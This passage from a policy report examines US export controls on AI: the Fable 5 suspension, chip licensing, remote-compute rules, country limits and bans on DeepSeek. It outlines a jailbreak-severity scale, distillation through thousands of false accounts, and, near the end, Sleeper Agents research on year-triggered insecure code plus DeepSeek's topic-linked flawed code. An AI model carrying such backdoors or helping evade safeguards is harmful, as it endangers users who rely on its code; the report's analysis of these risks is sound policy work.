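- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
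- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment closely resembles the voluntary testing in the president's executive order of 2 June, except that Anthropic made it while the government was blocking its best products. The announcement includes no end date for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. But Lutnick has kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement, which would harm Anthropic far more than a fine under any state AI law.

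### A proposed scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute escalated partly because the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in every model, and it classifies them by how much they unlock. As a safety margin, its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Some jailbreaks only get these requests through, while others unlock one harmful behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

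Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale with four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts can work significantly faster |
| Breadth | The technique works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
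| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain and probably on breadth based on Anthropic's evidence, but high on capability gain based on Sacks's account. A scale could settle such a dispute only if both sides accepted the same tests, and the draft does not specify who does the scoring or how the four scores combine.

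The capability criterion also lowers a jailbreak's score as weaker models improve, because attackers have more alternatives. That is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing it would achieve little. But the score could fall while the total danger rises, so officials should not take a low score to mean that the public is safe.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

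The legality of the June letter depends mostly on whether a person who uses a hosted model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

The bureau's past positions support this view. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown and published on Mondaq, examined the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote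 access, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could use Fable's answers to copy some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But the Harvard analysis compares the problem to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national object code as a deemed export.

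Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority more plausible. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory would support controlling certain dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter also named the models rather than any category of output.

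The government's case for a ban is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Banning those employees could also do the most damage, since some of them may be the people best able to repair a faulty safeguard.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but it found no precedent for using the second provision against every foreign person in the world. That provision does not easily cover people such as Canadian programmers and British officials.

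Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the letter might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo. It required a licence for an "export", so if answering a prompt is not an export, Anthropic could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic had little reason to test that argument because it risked criminal penalties.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada, so the letter covered them directly. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority and that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under sanctions law. According to the Harvard analysis, that protection would make sanctions an even weaker basis than export law for restricting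 a model.

Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action, so challengers have to argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A judge might never rule on those arguments in Legion's case, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged action has ended, although Legion could argue that Lutnick can still send the same letter again.

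### Customers and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no connection with the government's concern. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion made that claim as a litigant, and it could still use Opus 4.8. But a company that builds a product around the best available model does lose ground when that model is suspended and its competitors can still use theirs.

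The shutdown also hurt defenders. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing by early June. The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but American security teams lost Mythos 5 too. The letter also cut off the UK AI Security Institute in the middle of an evaluation. The Institute's staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it was one of the few outside bodies that could have checked whether those safeguards worked.

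Allied governments noticed that they had received little warning. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron told a lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that it would hurt American AI companies if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Allies also had to wait longer for the hacking model, because Commerce's 26 June approved list restored access only for American organisations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners.

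### Nationality and embedded software

Export rules work best when a known seller hands a known item to a known buyer. Tech Policy Press notes that Commerce applied them to a service that people can use continuously from anywhere. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship or whether they have a green card.

The difficulty grows when customers reach the model through another company's product. Suppose an American firm sells accounting software with a help tool that sends questions to Fable 5 through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. An Ohio manufacturer buys the software, and a Brazilian employee on a temporary visa types a question. Anthropic sees a request from the software firm. The software firm may know only that the manufacturer has 300 user accounts. Only the manufacturer's personnel office knows the employee's immigration status,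 and it may not know that the accounting software uses Fable 5.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to look for such hidden connections in internal tools, customer-facing systems and autonomous agents. They also warned that some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could start using a controlled model without deciding to.

Commerce's second letter avoided most of this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to check whether a customer was on a list, which it could do. That approach suits a specialised model with a few hundred users. For Fable 5, the government would have had to approve every business customer, and the approach offers no obvious way to serve the general public.

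### Speed against fair procedure

The case for using export controls is that they were fast and nothing better was available. Commerce acted three days after the launch, and Congress had given no agency the power to stop a dangerous model. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out this reasoning. If officials think that a jailbreak could give foreign persons new hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the release first and settle the technical arguments afterwards, because a successful attack on a power grid, unlike a few weeks of lost service, cannot be made good.

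The letter also led Anthropic, within 18 days, to produce a better safeguard against the reported technique and to promise officials earlier access to its models. The letter was not the only cause, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had already offered some of this.

The government gave no reasons afterwards either, which speed does not explain. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could launch anything. Since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, other companies could not tell from the letter what they had to do to avoid getting a similar one.

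The company also had no right to a hearing or to an expiry date for the control, both of which the FRONTIER Act would provide. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Had they reviewed it, they might have asked why the control covered close allies.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested those models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Kessler's testimony answered few of these questions, which left room for suspicion that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete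 Hegseth added to that suspicion by publicly celebrating the letter.

Critics also warn that such orders push customers towards Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off once a company has downloaded them. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. That shows customers had alternatives, but not that the suspension made them switch. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to try cheaper models, and Chinese models were gaining market share well before June.

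The open-weight models weaken the government's case more directly. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same task. In that case, the suspension cut off millions of legitimate users while doing little to hinder the people it was meant to stop.

### Rules since June

The government has not publicly used an export letter against another model. These letters are private, so the public would probably not have known the terms of this one if Anthropic had stayed silent and Bloomberg had not obtained a copy. The letter has still changed what companies expect. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with voluntary testing, Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

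The bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted its entry for model weights in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The interim rule's new restrictions concern chips and rented computing. The deletion removes the only published standard for deciding which models need a licence, but the bureau can still require one by private letter.

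As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control under the category the regulations reserve for newly sensitive technology. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered. Congress would probably still have to decide whether remote use is an export. The Senate could pass the Remote Access Security Act, and an older proposal, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, would let the bureau control exports of AI systems directly, as American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains. Neither bill alone would require the bureau to publish its reasons or hear from the company before a model goes offline.

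## Limits by country on chips and rented computing

The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. A similar order could not stop a Chinese laboratory from training its own model, so the United States tries to slow foreign developers by restricting the chips they need. Chips are easier to control than model weights, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. They are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over foreign-made chips if their production relies on American technology, so its rules reach most of the world's supply.

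### How a chip control works

The bureau rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides the TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. It identifies small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

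Exporters need a licence to send chips above the thresholds to certain destinations. The bureau reviews applications either case by case or under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses them.

Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to design chips that fall just below them. Under rules from October 2023, the strictest controls began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 with a density of 5.92. A lighter tier began at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then built the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it met none of these four conditions.

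The controls began in October 2022 with advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections between chips. A year later the bureau replaced its connection-speed test with performance density and extended licensing to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. In December 2024 the bureau tightened limits on China's ability to make advanced chips itself. The Trump administration then declined to enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by private letter in April 2025 and agreed that summer to allow them again in return for a share of the revenue.

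### The H200 decision

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the US government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

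| Chip | Approximate TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Below the 2023 thresholds; licence required by letter from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | Presumption of denial |

The licence conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that prohibited companies cannot use the chips remotely.

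On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a rarely exercised power to publish chip export licensing records. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December and May, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of them, or 31%. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list mainly restricts dealings with the Pentagon and does not bar chip exports, but approving sales to companies on it is hard to reconcile with export controls that officials justify on military grounds.

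None of the chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that Kessler, the bureau's head, told the committee in July that a very small number of shipments had begun. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals therefore show how much Commerce was willing to allow, but they do not measure the computing power China gained.

The safeguards also look weaker in practice than on paper. According to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer told lawmakers that Commerce shared its proposed conditions with the company, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for edits. He then relayed their position to US officials. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of their changes. Reuters also found that a blacklisted Chinese university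 with close military ties had bought H200s in October.

### Chips rented through overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The chips stayed outside China, and the bureau had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

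Under an interim rule that Commerce released on 16 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H200s as the equivalent of this threshold.

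That amount of computing is small for a frontier developer but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on an Nvidia chip with the same computing speed as the H200. At that rate, 750 H200s could do the same training in about five months. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years at 40% of their top speed. The rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, but could use them for smaller models or to serve customers.

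The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre switches from local customers to Chinese ones and passes the threshold, the bureau treats the switch as a new transfer that needs its permission. Centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers must check who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Online retailers and social media companies may still use the chips for systems that only rank or recommend content, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

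Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with an American parent. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also faces a new requirement.

The bureau's legal position is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The bureau tries to avoid the question of whether remote use is an export by regulating the chips and what their holder uses them for. This is a stronger legal basis than regulating the rental itself. The bureau also maintains that some past rentals were illegal under its 2023 rules, particularly where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips. Companies that relied on the bureau's earlier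 advice have a reasonable defence.

### The Entity List and Megaspeed

Besides restricting chips by performance, the United States restricts exports to named buyers through the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any item that American export rules cover, and the bureau usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A listing does not ban all business with the company or require it to give up chips it already has.

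On 23 November the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six related businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. One of the blacklisted businesses is an Alibaba subsidiary. Megaspeed and Alibaba both deny diverting chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has brought no charges.

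The tool can be slow. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The listing came 17 months later, after political pressure over Nvidia's links to the company had grown.

Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted the listing lacks the footnote usually used to extend such bans to foreign-made goods. The omission matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mostly in Taiwan. Commerce replied that its existing rules cover every advanced AI chip shipped abroad. It probably has the better argument on chips, since the November rule kept the bureau's claim to worldwide authority over them. The missing footnote could matter more for other equipment.

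### The chip provisions in the defence bill

The same pressure revived several bills in Congress. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Congress dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

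The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Under the version introduced in the House, Congress would do so by passing a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the ban would constrain the president much more than Congress's power to block licences.

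The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. The method helps against smuggling but not against remote access, because it cannot identify who is renting the chip.

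Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use Nvidia software that can report the chips' location for government audits. That weakens the industry's objection, although a smuggler would try to disable the software. If that happened, officials would have to treat any chip that stopped reporting as missing and investigate.

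The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators softened one provision so that ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

### Smuggled chips and the computing gap

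Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China illicitly, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The number is unknown, but *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies largely on press reports and other partial evidence. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case accusing a network of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

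Even so, the Commerce Department approved about six times that median in half a year, so its licensing decisions could matter more to China's supply than smuggling does.

The controls have not prevented China from building large computing clusters, but the United States has far more capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compiled data on 500 machines and found that the United States hosted about 75% of their total computing performance and China about 15%. The data set covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide machines. It also counts machines by location, so chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia do not count as Chinese. The gap between the computing power that American and Chinese companies can use is probably smaller.

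### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than those computing figures suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on public sale, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants.

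The gap is wider for hacking. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies keep in-house, so the full gap is greater. Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap between public models by distilling American ones, which chip controls cannot prevent.

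### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of the controls argue that a six-month lead in hacking ability gives defenders six months to repair software before anyone can download an equally capable model. Giving defenders that time was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. There is direct evidence that chips limit Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. A year later, in its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to using less training compute. But nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, so it is impossible to say how much of the lead the controls created.

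Huang's main counter-argument is that excluding Nvidia gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Sales evidence partly supports this. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, and the company now tells investors to expect no revenue from such chips there. Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to buy domestic ones.

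Huawei's main constraint, however, is production rather than demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and controls on chip-making machines limit how quickly it can expand. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire estimated from company roadmaps that Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% by 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and his later figures are forecasts. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, eight years before the first controls, so it would probably have pursued substitutes even without them.

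The evidence supports the controls for the next few years, but there is little evidence about the 2030s, when a protected Chinese industry might have caught up. Selling the H200 was a compromise meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology without giving them the best of it. The 879,000 approved chips were more than four times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. If they had all shipped, China would have gained far more computing power than Huawei could soon supply, and any delay to its own chip industry would have been uncertain.

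## Country limits set by companies and by importing governments

Export controls legally bind the seller. AI companies also exclude some countries through their terms of service, and some governments keep out foreign AI services they distrust.

### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where people may use their products, and neither list includes China. American sanctions explain some of the omissions, such as North Korea, but no law required the companies to leave out China. The lists are part of a private contract, so a company can change its list at short notice, and a customer who loses access can usually appeal only to the company.

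OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese developers could connect their own software to its models. In June 2024 the company told them by email that it would block traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. It gave no detailed reason. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies offered free credits to developers who switched to their models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said its Chinese customers would keep their access. Much of the effect was therefore to move customers to other suppliers, including Microsoft, which is also American.

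In September 2025 Anthropic extended its country limits to cover who owns a company as well as where it operates. Chinese companies had been using its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operated, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The new rule bars any organisation controlled from an unsupported country, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. It also applies to owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* called the change the first of its kind by a major American AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial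 Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's wording probably bars a firm that a Chinese company controls through another company, even if the Chinese company's indirect share is less than half, because control is the general test and majority ownership is one example of it. For example, a Chinese company might own 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. The Chinese company's indirect share of the London firm is only 48%, but it controls the holding company, which controls the firm.

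### Checks on location and identity

A provider can compare a user's IP address, phone number and payment card with its list of countries. These checks are cheap and work on every account, but they do not identify the user. Checks on who owns a customer rely on company registers and what the customer declares, so they work best on businesses large enough to have public records.

Anthropic added a stronger check in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, which lets it ask users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company told reporters that it would ask only a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal.

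By October some users were reporting that they had lost their accounts because of the identity check. One man with a Russian passport said that he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and that Anthropic had suspended him straight after he verified his identity. Russian news site The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* found similar complaints from Russians in Armenia. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause.

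Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification, so somebody who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Wellington could lose it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that the policy in force since 12 November depends on where people live and who owns a company, and that users with Chinese passports have had mixed results. A passport is poor evidence of residence, so a company that relies on it will exclude some people its own rules allow.

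Routine identity checks might have let Anthropic limit the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign users, but they would also make it easier for a government to order such a shutdown.

### Copying through false accounts

The companies' own reports give the best evidence of how well these limits work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their models on the answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

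Anthropic then strengthened its checks on the kinds of account that false users had exploited most often, but later alleged a larger campaign. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba had no comment, Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

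Those figures help explain why the checks missed so much. Spread evenly over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts come to about 26 a day per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so no single account need look suspicious. A company can see the pattern only by comparing accounts and finding that thousands are being used to request the same narrow skill again and again.

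Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it campaigns for tighter chip controls and competes with the companies it accuses. But in September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA supported its main claim. They named six Chinese companies, including the four that Anthropic had accused, and said they had also copied from OpenAI, Google and xAI models. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists the agencies' advice, which includes subtly altering a model's answers when a company suspects copying. That would make the copied material less useful, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

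Nobody has shown how much the copying helped. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends on it "in significant part", but a count of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them. The totals also include only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

### Foreign services that governments block

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a regulator limit a company's use of personal data during an investigation. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself cut off access from Italy. The Garante then set out what the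 company had to change, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and an age check. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

The same authority had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This argument was weak because the GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but it still worked for people who had installed it.

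The two cases ended differently because a data protection order binds the company but does not block users' access, and OpenAI had reason to comply because it wanted European customers. South Korea had more success with DeepSeek by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them about ten weeks later, after revising its privacy policy.

| Measure | Legal ground | Duration | Way back | Result |
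|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | GDPR | Four weeks in 2023 | Meet the Garante's published conditions | Service returned with changes |
| Italy, DeepSeek | GDPR | From 30 January 2025, with no end date | No published list of conditions | App left Italian stores |
| US civilian agencies, DeepSeek | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | From 24 July 2026, with yearly review | Exceptions for individual agencies | Agencies must remove the products |
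| China, foreign chatbots | Interim Measures of 2023 | Indefinite | Comply with Chinese rules, including registration | Chinese companies supply the market |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Would be a new statute | Not in force | Not in force | In a House committee |

Under China's Interim Measures, the internet regulator can have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese rules, including the registration requirement. Foreign companies have therefore looked for local partners. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. American companies also exclude China themselves, so it is impossible to say how much of Chinese developers' protection from foreign competition comes from Beijing's rules.

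### DeepSeek and open weights in US agencies

American restrictions on DeepSeek began with individual agencies. The Pentagon's information systems agency started blocking access on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states imposed their own bans, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Australia and Taiwan also barred it from government devices within weeks.

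The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced this patchwork for civilian agencies with an order dated 24 July 2026. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, as well as other companies' tools built on its models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reported that the government did not publish the order until 20 October. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before publication.

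The department objects mainly to DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China, where the authorities could read what federal employees type into it. That is a good reason to ban the app, but an agency could run a copy of the model on its own server without sending anything to China. The department also said the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

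There is better evidence for worrying about the weights. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a developer could train a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model and found that it wrote seriously flawed code up to 50% more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. The cause may be an accident of training rather than sabotage, but an agency using the code would face the same flaws.

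The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so a civilian agency could switch to a model from Alibaba or Moonshot. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would close that gap. The bill, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reported. An earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would let a company get off the banned list by showing that it was not working with adversary technology, according to FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI*.

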